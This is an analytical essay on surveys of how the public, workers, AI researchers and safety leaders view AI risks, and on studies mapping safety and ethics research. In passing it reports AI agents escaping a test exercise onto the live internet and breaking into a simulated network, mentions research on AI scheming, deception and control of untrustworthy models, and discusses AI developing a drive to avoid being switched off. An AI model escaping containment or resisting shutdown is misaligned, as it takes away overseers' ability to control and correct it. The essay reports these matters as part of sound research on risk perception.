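A survey from Saudi Arabia is a weak test of whether the American pattern holds outside the West. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (AlDakheel, Alshehre and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 330 Saudis recruited through WhatsApp, social media and printed QR codes in Riyadh. Concern about job loss was highest among people with master's degrees, at 35%, but that was only about ten of 28 people, and the differences in job fears by education weren't statistically significant. Of the concerns tested, only worry about inaccurate content differed significantly by education. The results are consistent with the American pattern, but also with there being no pattern.

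### Other people's jobs

Most people who fear job losses seem to be thinking at least partly of other people's jobs. In the UK, 69% of the public worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, but only 38% of workers worried about AI replacing them. In the United States, 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

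The people who worry most about dependency on AI are often not the ones who depend on it. King's College London asked half of its public sample whether AI was making people worse at thinking for themselves, and 60% thought it was. When it asked the other half whether AI was doing this to them personally, only 27% thought so. Anthropic asked Americans how much disruption they would feel if AI disappeared tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't.

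### Income and power at work

Most of these comparisons measure class by education alone, which is a poor guide to how much losing a job would hurt. A self-employed plumber without a degree may earn more than a university lecturer on a temporary contract. A consultant with a year's savings can get through a layoff that would make a cleaner lose her home. Anthropic weighted its sample to match the population on education but not on income.

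Income sometimes shows the opposite pattern from education. *AI at Work* (2026) reports a survey of American workers by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos. Among workers earning less than $50,000 a year, 10% believed AI would replace their jobs altogether, twice the share among high earners. More than one in five of the low earners thought AI would make their jobs worse, for example by making their tasks harder or less fulfilling.

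This doesn't necessarily conflict with the greater worry among graduates. A tax accountant may worry about AI because it can do half her work, but still expect to keep her job and use AI to do it faster. A call-centre worker may expect a chatbot to replace him. In the same survey, 46% of workers with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their jobs, compared with 19% of those with a high school education. British graduates were both more worried about their own jobs and more excited about AI making those jobs easier or more interesting. To test this explanation properly, a survey would have to ask the same workers about their education, pay, tasks and savings.

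*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, provides the best evidence that income matters separately from education. The researchers surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 about eight uses of AI, and they included extra people on low incomes (a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size). They scored each person's view of each use by subtracting the person's concern from the benefit that person saw. People on low incomes scored lower than others, even after the researchers allowed for education, digital skills, awareness of the technology, age and gender.

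Low-income respondents were less concerned than average about chatbots such as ChatGPT (42% against 47%). They also saw less benefit in nearly all eight technologies, perhaps because some of them encounter AI mainly through benefits offices. Less educated Americans showed a similar pattern.

Another class difference is between employers and workers. King's College London surveyed 506 senior decision-makers at UK businesses, and 37% expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates, compared with 54% of workers. Half of the decision-makers said that cutting staff because of AI would be a straightforward business decision or a positive step. Among people who gave an opinion, about 66% of employers and 71% of the public expected AI to increase inequality. The order reverses, to 60% of employers and 51% of the public, when "don't know" answers are included, because 28% of the public didn't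 know.

### Race and the use of AI

The largest racial groups in the United States give similar answers to general questions about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 52% of white, 51% of Black and 47% of Hispanic Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. These similar levels of general concern don't rule out racial differences on more specific questions.

Concern differs much more by ethnicity for particular uses of AI. In the UK, 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people were concerned about police use of facial recognition, against 39% of the public. AI that decides eligibility for welfare benefits concerned 71% of Black people and 59% of the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed only 198 Black people, which gives a margin of error of about seven points, but both gaps between Black respondents and the public are larger than that.

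Black and Asian Britons were more likely than the public to be concerned about facial recognition, but mostly for the same reasons. More than 60% of both groups feared false accusations, compared with 54% of the public, and all three groups were about equally worried that the technology would gather and share personal information. Black and Asian respondents weren't hostile to AI in general, since 80% of each group thought general-purpose chatbots were beneficial, compared with 63% of the public.

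This supports part of the critics' case. A mostly white panel asked to rank uses of AI would probably put police facial recognition lower than a mostly Black panel would. Black American workers are also more likely to expect AI to replace their job outright, with 12% telling Groundwork Collaborative that it would, compared with 4% of white workers.

Concern about bias is harder to judge, because many people hope AI will reduce bias. In the UK survey, 44% of people chose "less likely to discriminate" as a benefit of using AI to assess loans. People are also unlikely to worry about a system they have never heard of. While 90% knew about police facial recognition, only 18% had heard of AI being used to assess welfare claims. When the researchers described that use, 59% were concerned, but nearly all of them would probably not have mentioned it in response to an open-text question.

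### Gender and age

Women are warier of AI than men. In Kennedy and colleagues' survey, 55% of American women and 45% of American men were more concerned than excited about AI. In the UK, 18% of women and 30% of men agreed that AI is positive for humanity. According to research that AlDakheel and colleagues cite, male AI experts are also more optimistic than female ones.

Male and female workers in the UK were about equally likely to think AI could do at least some of their work to the same standard (41% and 39%), so job fears don't seem to explain why women are warier of AI. Views on how AI affects thinking differed much more, with 46% of female students saying it was making them worse at thinking for themselves, compared with 28% of male students. Greater experience of online harm doesn't explain women's wariness either, at least going by people's own reports. British men were more likely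 than women to say they had encountered scams, deepfakes and other harms that AI may have generated. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that women may encounter fewer of these harms because they already limit what they do and share online.

Age differences in concern about AI have changed quickly in the United States. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 Americans, the figures were 55% and 59%. The share among under-30s had risen by eight points in the previous year. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

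Across all ages, 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked the question differently and shows that this imbalance isn't just a result of Pew's wording.

Worry about jobs is one likely reason for the change among young adults. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. British students are more hopeful about AI than the general public, yet 34% thought it would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public. Students have the most to gain from new kinds of work, but they are also about to apply for the junior jobs that many people expect AI to take.

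### Teachers, artists and other occupations

In Anthropic's survey, people in arts and design worried most about dependency, followed by educators. Teachers may be reporting what they see in class, because educators in Anthropic's interviews with Claude users were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to have witnessed cognitive atrophy. One teacher, who feared for her pupils' minds rather than her own job, told Pew that children need to develop curiosity and problem-solving skills with their own brains. Artists might fear dependency because they see others giving up a skill that took years to learn, but the ranking doesn't show their reasons.

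Comparisons between office and manual workers are too broad to be very useful. Groundwork Collaborative found that 54% of white-collar workers and 21% of blue-collar workers used AI at work at least monthly. "White-collar" covers both a law firm partner, who may profit from AI, and a paralegal, whose work it could do. Surveys that ask the public which jobs are at risk don't measure what people in those jobs fear. In the UK, 46% of people expected AI to replace or reduce the number of computer programmers, and 44% expected the same for graphic designers, while 55% expected it to change how teachers and doctors work.

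Lawyers and health workers may be the first to notice some harms, such as an invented precedent in a brief or a mistranslated prescription. Anthropic does not single out either group in its published results. AlDakheel and colleagues compared fears of job loss by sector and found a barely significant difference, but their sample included only four healthcare workers.

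## What AI researchers and safety leaders fear, compared with the public

Artists and health workers have little say in what an AI safety team works on, while AI researchers and the leaders of safety organisations have much more. It therefore matters whether researchers and safety leaders fear the same harms as everyone else. Ordinary AI researchers agree with the public about many harms and are much less alarmed about catastrophe than safety leaders are, so the evidence only partly fits the view of critics who suspect that the two groups' fears differ from the public's.

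### Experts and the public disagree about jobs but not about bias

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the summer and autumn of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited, compared with 11% and 51% of the public.

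On specific harms, the gap between the two groups varies a great deal.

| Extremely or very concerned about | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

This is a stricter test than the one in Anthropic's survey, which counted anyone who was at least somewhat worried.

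Experts may worry less about jobs because they expect to do well themselves. Of the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But experts were as worried as the public about bias and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. The harms Pew Research Center describes don't include weapons or loss of control, so the comparison can't show whether experts fear a catastrophe more than the public does.

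Female experts were about twice as likely as male experts to be mainly concerned about AI (24% against 11%). Female experts were also far more worried about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information, but about as worried as men about job loss. Among the public, most gender differences on specific harms were small. A research field with few women may therefore give bias less weight than a balanced one would. But the shortage of women explains little of the overall gap between experts and the public. If half of the experts had been women, about 18% of all the experts would have been mainly concerned, still only about a third of the public's figure.

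Many experts accept part of the critics' argument. In Pew's survey, 73% of experts thought AI designers take white adults' views into account at least somewhat well, but only 27% thought so about Black adults. Pew surveyed too few Black or Hispanic experts to report their answers separately.

### What researchers write when nobody gives them a list

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) let researchers name their own worries. In June 2024 they emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from those who had posted AI papers on a preprint server between January 2020 and February 2024. Within a month, 7,595 had started the questionnaire and 5,318 had finished it. The team kept 4,260 responses, all from people who had finished and consented.

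The questionnaire was available only in English. Of the respondents, 81% were men and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. They lived in 92 countries, but only about 7% were in low- and middle-income countries other than China and India.

When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 10.6% of respondents named malicious use, 9.9% incorrect or inappropriate use, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Only 4.5% named bias and 3.4% existential risk. Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%).

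Researchers rarely put existential risk first, but that could understate their concern about it, as seems to have happened with bias. Fewer than one in twenty UCL respondents named bias unprompted, while over half of Pew's experts were extremely or very concerned about it when they saw it on a list. The two surveys reached different people, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

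The UCL team also showed researchers a list of harms from a 2023 survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They disagreed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers, but 36% of the British public, thought AI wouldn't have a positive impact on people's lives. Americans with and without degrees differ in much the same way.

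### How the answers became 3%

O'Donovan and colleagues use the low figure for existential risk, which they round to 3%, to challenge AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative dangers, but the figure depends on how they sorted the answers.

After an experiment with automatic sorting failed, one researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. The team discussed these and refined them to 51, then sorted all 3,718 answers by hand, placing each in up to three categories. Several categories cover worries about very capable AI systems.

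| Category | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Relying on AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing whether it shares our interests |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% | AGI arriving before anyone is ready for it |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People gradually losing power as AI systems become more capable |

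A safety researcher would probably put "alignment and control" together with existential risk, since loss of control is the main way AI is supposed to cause extinction. Combined, the two come to between 4.0% and 7.4%, depending on how many answers were in both. All five categories together could reach 12%, more than malicious use on its own. As in Anthropic's interviews, fear of an AI-assisted plague would probably count as malicious use.

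Twelve per cent is too high as a measure of fear of catastrophe, since the respondent who found AGI "the most interesting", for example, may not have been worried about extinction. If categories can be combined to measure that fear, they can also be combined for other concerns. Nearly a quarter of respondents mentioned at least one of four kinds of bad use (malicious, mistaken, excessive or uncritical), and bias and inequality together could account for up to 8.3%. However the answers are sorted, most researchers named something other than runaway AI. But the "3%" is at the bottom of the reasonable range, and using it in a headline would give a false sense of precision.

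Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in the Responsible AI UK article that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. She still considers these fears a small part of the picture.

The researchers' main worries also varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Of the 51% who did, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of the others. Hype was the main worry for 2% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 10% of those who didn't. That makes sense, since someone who expects the technology to stall has more reason to fear wasted money than a takeover.

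### Giving extinction a 5% chance and worrying about fake videos

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. The same person could give this answer and one consistent with the UCL result, so the two findings may be compatible even though they seem to conflict.

Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that fake videos will mislead voters at her country's next election, and thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. She writes "fake videos" when asked what worries her most, because she saw one last week that her uncle believed. She can then write 5% when asked for the probability of extinction without contradicting herself.

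Suppose that 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but only three name existential risk as their main worry. A survey of main worries would accurately report that 3% of them worry most about existential risk, while a survey of probability estimates would also be accurate in reporting a median of 5%.

The 2023 survey found something similar among its participants. Besides estimating the chance of extinction, about half of them rated how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, compared with 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses.

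Researchers' worries and probability estimates don't show how they would divide a budget. The woman who worries about fake videos might still fund work on extinction first, if she compares harms by their expected death toll. The 2023 survey came closer to measuring priorities by asking how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and 70% wanted it prioritised more than it was. The question defined such research broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising risks, so we can't tell whether they had the narrow kind in mind. Half of the participants also saw an example about bias, which made no difference to their answers.

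### What each team says about the other's survey

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the 2023 survey treated AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking them for a probability hid how uncertain and varied their opinions were. They also point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey.

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that UCL's methods were worse in most relevant ways. She contrasts the UCL survey's 4% response rate with her survey's 15%. She also criticises the UCL team for leaving out a fifth of the completed questionnaires and for not reporting any attempt to check whether people who didn't reply had different views, and says it was unclear how the team chose whom to survey.

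The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace's figure of 4% counts only the responses that the team analysed. Counting everyone who reached the end, the rate is about 5% for UCL and 14% for Grace's survey. Her survey had a higher response rate by any of these measures. Her complaint about how UCL chose its sample no longer holds, because the 2026 paper describes the random selection in detail.

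A higher response rate doesn't help much if the people who reply are unusual, and researchers who fear extinction may have been keener to take part in Grace's survey. To reduce this problem, her team offered payment and sent an invitation that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Among participants who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%, so a small group of very worried researchers can't have produced the headline figure. The views of the 85% of invited people who didn't reply are still unknown.

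The UCL team's objection to asking for probabilities is harder to answer. Of the three versions of Grace's extinction question, the general one had a median answer of 5%. The version limited to a loss of human control had a median of 10%, although it should never be higher, because it covers only some of the ways extinction could happen. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, so people gave it a higher number.

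*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an earlier study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Their estimates were almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of very unlikely events. Grace doubts that something similar explains the 5%, because a person who means a tiny fraction of 1% would most naturally round to zero or one. Her reasoning is plausible, but it doesn't show that 5% is an accurate forecast.

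AI Impacts makes the more modest claim that the survey disproves the idea that nobody working in AI takes the danger seriously, and the evidence supports this. Grace also admits that "extinction" may be a misleading summary, since the question included permanent disempowerment and some participants wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

### Loss of control looks likelier to the public

The public may fear losing control of AI more than experts do, although the common picture is of experts who dread runaway machines and ordinary people who worry about their jobs. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the public had deep fears about a total loss of human control, which experts thought unlikely. The article is based on *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, for which Brauner,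 Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academics who worked on AI, most of them in Germany.

Each person rated 15 statements, chosen at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The table shows average scores on a scale from −100 to +100. A likelihood of +18 means people leaned slightly towards "will happen", not that they saw an 18% chance.

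| In 10 years, AI ... | Likelihood, academics | Likelihood, public | Good or bad, academics | Good or bad, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| divides society | +44 | +42 | −78 | −40 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 | +3 | −34 |

On average, the public thought AI was more likely than not to escape human control, while the academics thought it wasn't. The two groups were equally convinced that AI would divide society, but the academics considered that much worse than the public did.

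The row on jobs may help to explain Pew's results. The academics were, if anything, more certain than the public that AI would destroy many jobs, but they didn't see this as clearly bad. If American experts think similarly, the gap between experts and the public on job loss is about whether it would be harmful. An academic may think of machines taking over boring work, while a warehouse worker may worry about paying the rent. A forecast of how many jobs will be lost wouldn't settle that disagreement.

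But the German study has weaknesses. Only about 25 academics rated each statement, and the team found them through its own contacts, by emailing authors and speakers, and by asking people to pass on the invitation. The scale had no middle option, so people with no idea whether AI would destroy humanity had to lean one way or the other. When asked how bad the destruction of humanity would be, the public gave an average score of only −43, which suggests that some people weren't taking the question very seriously. The gap on loss of control is wide enough to be interesting, but the exact scores aren't very reliable.

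The two groups also formed different overall opinions of AI because they weighed its risks and benefits differently. When judging whether AI was good or bad, academics gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks, while the public gave them about twice as much. An academic and a member of the public could therefore agree on how dangerous a system is and still disagree about whether it is a good thing.

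### The leaders of the safety field

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The lowest estimate was 5%, the same as the median among AI researchers in 2023.

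The leaders' question didn't mention AI, so their estimates could include a nuclear war or a natural pandemic, and at least one leader was thinking mainly of nuclear war. The researchers' question covered only AI but had no deadline. Another leader put the chance of extinction below 10% and expected permanent disempowerment to be the greater danger.

The bigger problem is how people come to be in this group. Someone who thinks existential risk is negligible is unlikely to spend a career reducing it or to attend a summit about it, so the leaders' median would probably be high whatever the true risk was. Some critics within the field also complained that the organisers had favoured people with similar views, and that influential memos circulated before the event might have affected the answers. One organiser agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critics suggested,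 partly because many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

The leaders also expect powerful AI sooner than the researchers do. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is a harder test, and the leaders had seen over two more years of progress. Leaders who expected AGI earlier gave only slightly higher estimates of existential risk, so timing explains little of their disagreement about that risk.

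Their priorities were more surprising than their probability estimates. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on AI-enabled takeovers by people, such as a government that uses AI to make its rule permanent. On average, the group slightly favoured less work on takeovers by AI systems themselves. When they chose which areas most needed significantly more resources, technical safety research came tenth out of 14, far behind advocacy and policy.

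The leaders may still have feared rogue AI. The survey asked where extra effort should go, and a leader could think rogue AI the greatest danger but believe other problems are more neglected. Many ordinary researchers also worry about authoritarian rule. In the 2023 survey, 73% thought that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### Agreeing that something should be a priority

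*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares surveys that asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. At the public event, held at Harvard in March 2026, 93% of attendees agreed before the speaker began.

The American public was far more willing to endorse the safety field's best-known statement than students at an elite university were. But people could agree with it without giving up any other priority, so 70% support doesn't mean the public would put extinction first.

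The Harvard students' and the event audience's results were more than 50 points apart, even though both surveys took place at the same university and used the same sentence. The gap shows how much survey results depend on who takes part, though the time between the surveys may explain some of it.

### Does knowing more make people more afraid?

AI researchers often attribute the public's fears to ignorance. In the 2023 survey, 55% of them said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Some safety researchers suspect that AI researchers are similarly ignorant.

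*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some evidence for this suspicion. It surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Most were academics, and around a tenth were safety researchers. Their opinions fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that they could switch off if it misbehaved, while people in the other saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself.

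The "tool" group knew less about the safety literature. Across the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew more about this idea were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

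That correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the study, and they naturally knew the terms and were worried about the risks. Field also gave participants a short text, which was a warning about AI, a warning about another technology, or a news article that avoided existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed participants' minds, though one might have expected them to if participants had simply never heard the arguments.

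The Harvard event did change minds, mostly among people who knew only a little about the subject. Nine of those 15 people raised their estimates of the risk, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. A talk may persuade people better than a page of text, or those who chose to attend may have been more open to persuasion.

The two clusters may also make experts look more divided than they are. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the participants agreed with both. Someone who thinks the danger is real but that people exaggerate it could sensibly hold both views.

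A much larger survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which compared 2,352 AI scientists with members of the public, suggests that mixed feelings are common. O'Donovan and colleagues report that about 41% of these scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, twice the share among the public. A quarter of the public were sceptical of AI, compared with fewer than one in ten scientists.

### How old the evidence is

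All of the large researcher surveys described here took place in 2023 or 2024.

| Survey | When people answered | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Brauner and colleagues: 119 academics and 1,100 Germans | Early 2023, according to Petrova | About 25 academics per statement |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*: 2,778 researchers | October 2023 | 85% of those invited didn't take part |
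| O’Donovan and colleagues: 4,260 researchers | June and July 2024 | English only, and about 95% didn't finish |
| Pew Research Center: 1,013 experts and 5,410 Americans | Summer and autumn 2024 | Few Black or Hispanic experts |
| Field: 111 experts | By early 2025 | About 90% didn't reply |
| Safety leaders: 59 people | February 2026 | All attended a summit on existential risk |

The UCL paper came out in March 2026 and Petrova's article in July 2026, but the answers they describe were already about two and three years old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

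*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer source, a panel of experts. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and develop new cures for cancer. A reader of that announcement disputes its summary of the answers. Either way, the figure measures how fast experts expect AI to improve, not how much they worry about it, and someone who hopes for new cancer drugs might welcome rapid progress.

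Researchers' forecasts of progress have changed faster than their estimates of disaster. Between 2022 and 2023, their estimate of when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016. This is some reason to think the 5% estimate might not have changed in the past three years either. But the researchers answered before AI agents escaped from one of AISI's exercises onto the live internet, or broke into its hardest simulated network without human help.

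## What safety researchers study and who they are

Researchers can work on problems quite different from the ones they fear. Someone who fears human extinction may train a chatbot to refuse rude requests because that was the job available. Surveys of researchers' worries therefore can't show whether safety research is narrow, and the best evidence is the research itself. Critics also say that the research is narrow because of who belongs to the field, a separate claim that is much harder to test.

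### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro argue that the definition of safety decides whose harm counts as catastrophe. To test this, they collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing, and three cover AI ethics.

A language model sorted the papers in two rounds. In the first, it classified each paper by its main focus as safety, ethics, reliability, or other machine learning. Silva and Oduro used the narrow definition of safety, so research on discrimination and privacy counted as ethics. In the second, the model reread the 8,374 safety and ethics papers, dropped those that treated safety or ethics as a side issue, and recorded how each remaining abstract dealt with harm and race.

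The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, even though the number of ethics papers had nearly quadrupled since 2020. However, the share of ethics papers at the seven technical conferences fell.

| | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
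| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Focus on race | 2 papers | 252 papers |
| Name Black communities | None | 77 papers |

Only eight safety papers mention race, and six of those mention it only as a feature of a dataset. Fewer than 2% of ethics papers name Black communities.

Some of the ethics papers found that safety tools caused racial harm. For example, filters for toxic language and some kinds of alignment training harmed speakers of African American English. A filter that blocks a harmless message because of the sender's dialect has failed as a safety measure, and its builders would want to know. But the papers presented these problems as ethics, so a safety engineer could easily miss them. This is better evidence for the critics than the number of papers about race.

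### Few papers on catastrophe either

Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with the dangers in the field's public warnings, which suggests that the field is not obsessed with doomsday. Fourteen of the 28 were about scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 tested for dangerous capabilities, two covered ways to control a model that might be untrustworthy, and one was about biological risk.

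Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers. Much of this work could help prevent a catastrophe, but it could also help with more ordinary problems, such as a chatbot swearing at customers. People who put catastrophe first can cite the 28 papers as evidence of neglect, but they would also have to accept that most safety research published at conferences isn't directly about the harms they use to justify its importance.

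The true figure is probably higher than 1.3%. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper one main topic, so a paper that examines a model's internal workings to detect lying may count as interpretability. They also left out journals, preprints, workshops, company reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. A company that tests whether its model could help someone build a weapon usually publishes the result in its own report, which these data exclude. The data wouldn't include AISI's hacking tests either. These exclusions could also leave out work on race, including new tests for bias.

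### How much the definitions explain

The contrast between 11.3% and 77.8% depends partly on what counts as harm to people. Silva and Oduro told the model not to count catastrophic risk or generic "harmful content" by itself, so an abstract that warned only of an engineered plague would count as not mentioning harm to people. Ethics research is by definition about harm to people and groups, so most ethics abstracts were bound to mention it. The figures show that safety papers rarely discuss social harms such as discrimination, but not that safety researchers ignore people.

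The definitions also affect the count of papers on race. Silva and Oduro classify research on social bias in language models as ethics, unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of the most capable models, so a safety team's study of racial stereotypes might well be counted as ethics.

Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer three measures that they consider independent of the labels. One, the number of safety papers that mention race, isn't really independent, because the labels decide which papers are safety papers. The other two are more independent. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described the racial harm in the language of safety. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the 254, but just 2.5% of all the papers. The four machine-learning conferences published only 30 of the 254, so the neglect seems to extend to machine learning generally.

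Abstracts also leave things out. If a team tested its filter on four dialects but reported the results only in the body of the paper, the paper would still count as not addressing race.

The labelling seems fairly reliable. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of the decisions about whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. One of the researchers then checked the papers the models disagreed on and mostly sided with the first model. But nobody checked the papers both models agreed on, where both could have made the same mistake.

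Under the broad definition of safety in *What Is AI Safety?*, Silva and Oduro's two groups become a single field of 6,408 papers. Two-thirds of the papers are about what Silva and Oduro call ethics, and 55% mention harm to people, so the field no longer looks narrow even though the papers are the same.

### Do the two camps work apart?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who co-authors papers with whom. They searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, used a language model to remove irrelevant results, and kept 6,442 papers. They report that 83.1% of co-author ties are between people in the same camp, safety or ethics. The camps are similar in size, so random pairing would give about 50%.

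Yet Roytburg and Miller also class 51% of the authors with two or more papers as "mixed", meaning their papers contain terms from both lists. If these authors belong to both camps, it is hard to see how so many collaborations could stay within one.

Safety researchers' ties stay within safety 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers' ties stay within ethics 68.2% of the time. The overall rate can exceed both if the calculation classes every author as either safety or ethics, with no mixed category. Of every 100 ties, 47 would then join two safety authors, 36 would join two ethics authors, and 17 would join one of each. Those 17 lower the rate for both camps but count only once in the overall figure.

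Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on one side. This can't be quite right, because someone who has written only safety papers can't have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers. The 17 ties between camps must therefore involve people who have written both kinds, and Roytburg and Miller most likely counted each of these people in the camp they lean towards. In that case, researchers mostly work with people who share their leaning, which is a much milder division than one between people who work only on safety and people who work only on ethics.

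The 51% figure probably also overstates how many people work on both safety and ethics. "Interpretability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a single paper that uses both words is enough for its author to be classified as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also measured what share of author pairs were connected by a chain of up to five co-author links. The share was 16.9% for pairs with one author from each camp, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author.

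The two studies agree much more about which papers count as ethics than about which count as safety. Silva and Oduro's data included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified as safety, but Silva and Oduro classified only 27% of them that way. They put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. The two studies agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

### An agenda from 13 countries

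In May 2026, more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Others came from India's technology ministry and the safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea.

The agenda summarises its priorities under seven policy areas. It covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and openly released models, which would be familiar to any company safety team. It also covers sexual images of children, harm to vulnerable users' mental health, and the reliability of AI agents at work. It calls for safety tests in many languages and says that researchers greatly neglect AI's effects on society. None of the seven areas is about discrimination or job loss, although the agenda lists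 labour and inequality among the subjects for field studies.

The international group produced a somewhat wider agenda, but not necessarily because it was international. The contributors justified the sections on mental health and sexual images by citing incidents from the previous year, including suicides in which chatbots had been involved. A group drawn only from California might have added the same sections. Most of the contributors were also scientists, officials or company staff, who may have more in common with their counterparts abroad than with people in other kinds of work, such as market traders, in their own countries.

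The meeting's format also ruled out much of what participants could have said about jobs, because the group started from the previous year's agenda and excluded policy research.

### Who works in the field

According to a September 2025 count, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar tasks. The count missed many academics who work on safety but don't call it that. Only one of the 70 technical organisations it listed was Chinese, and a reader suggested looking for omissions among Chinese institutes.

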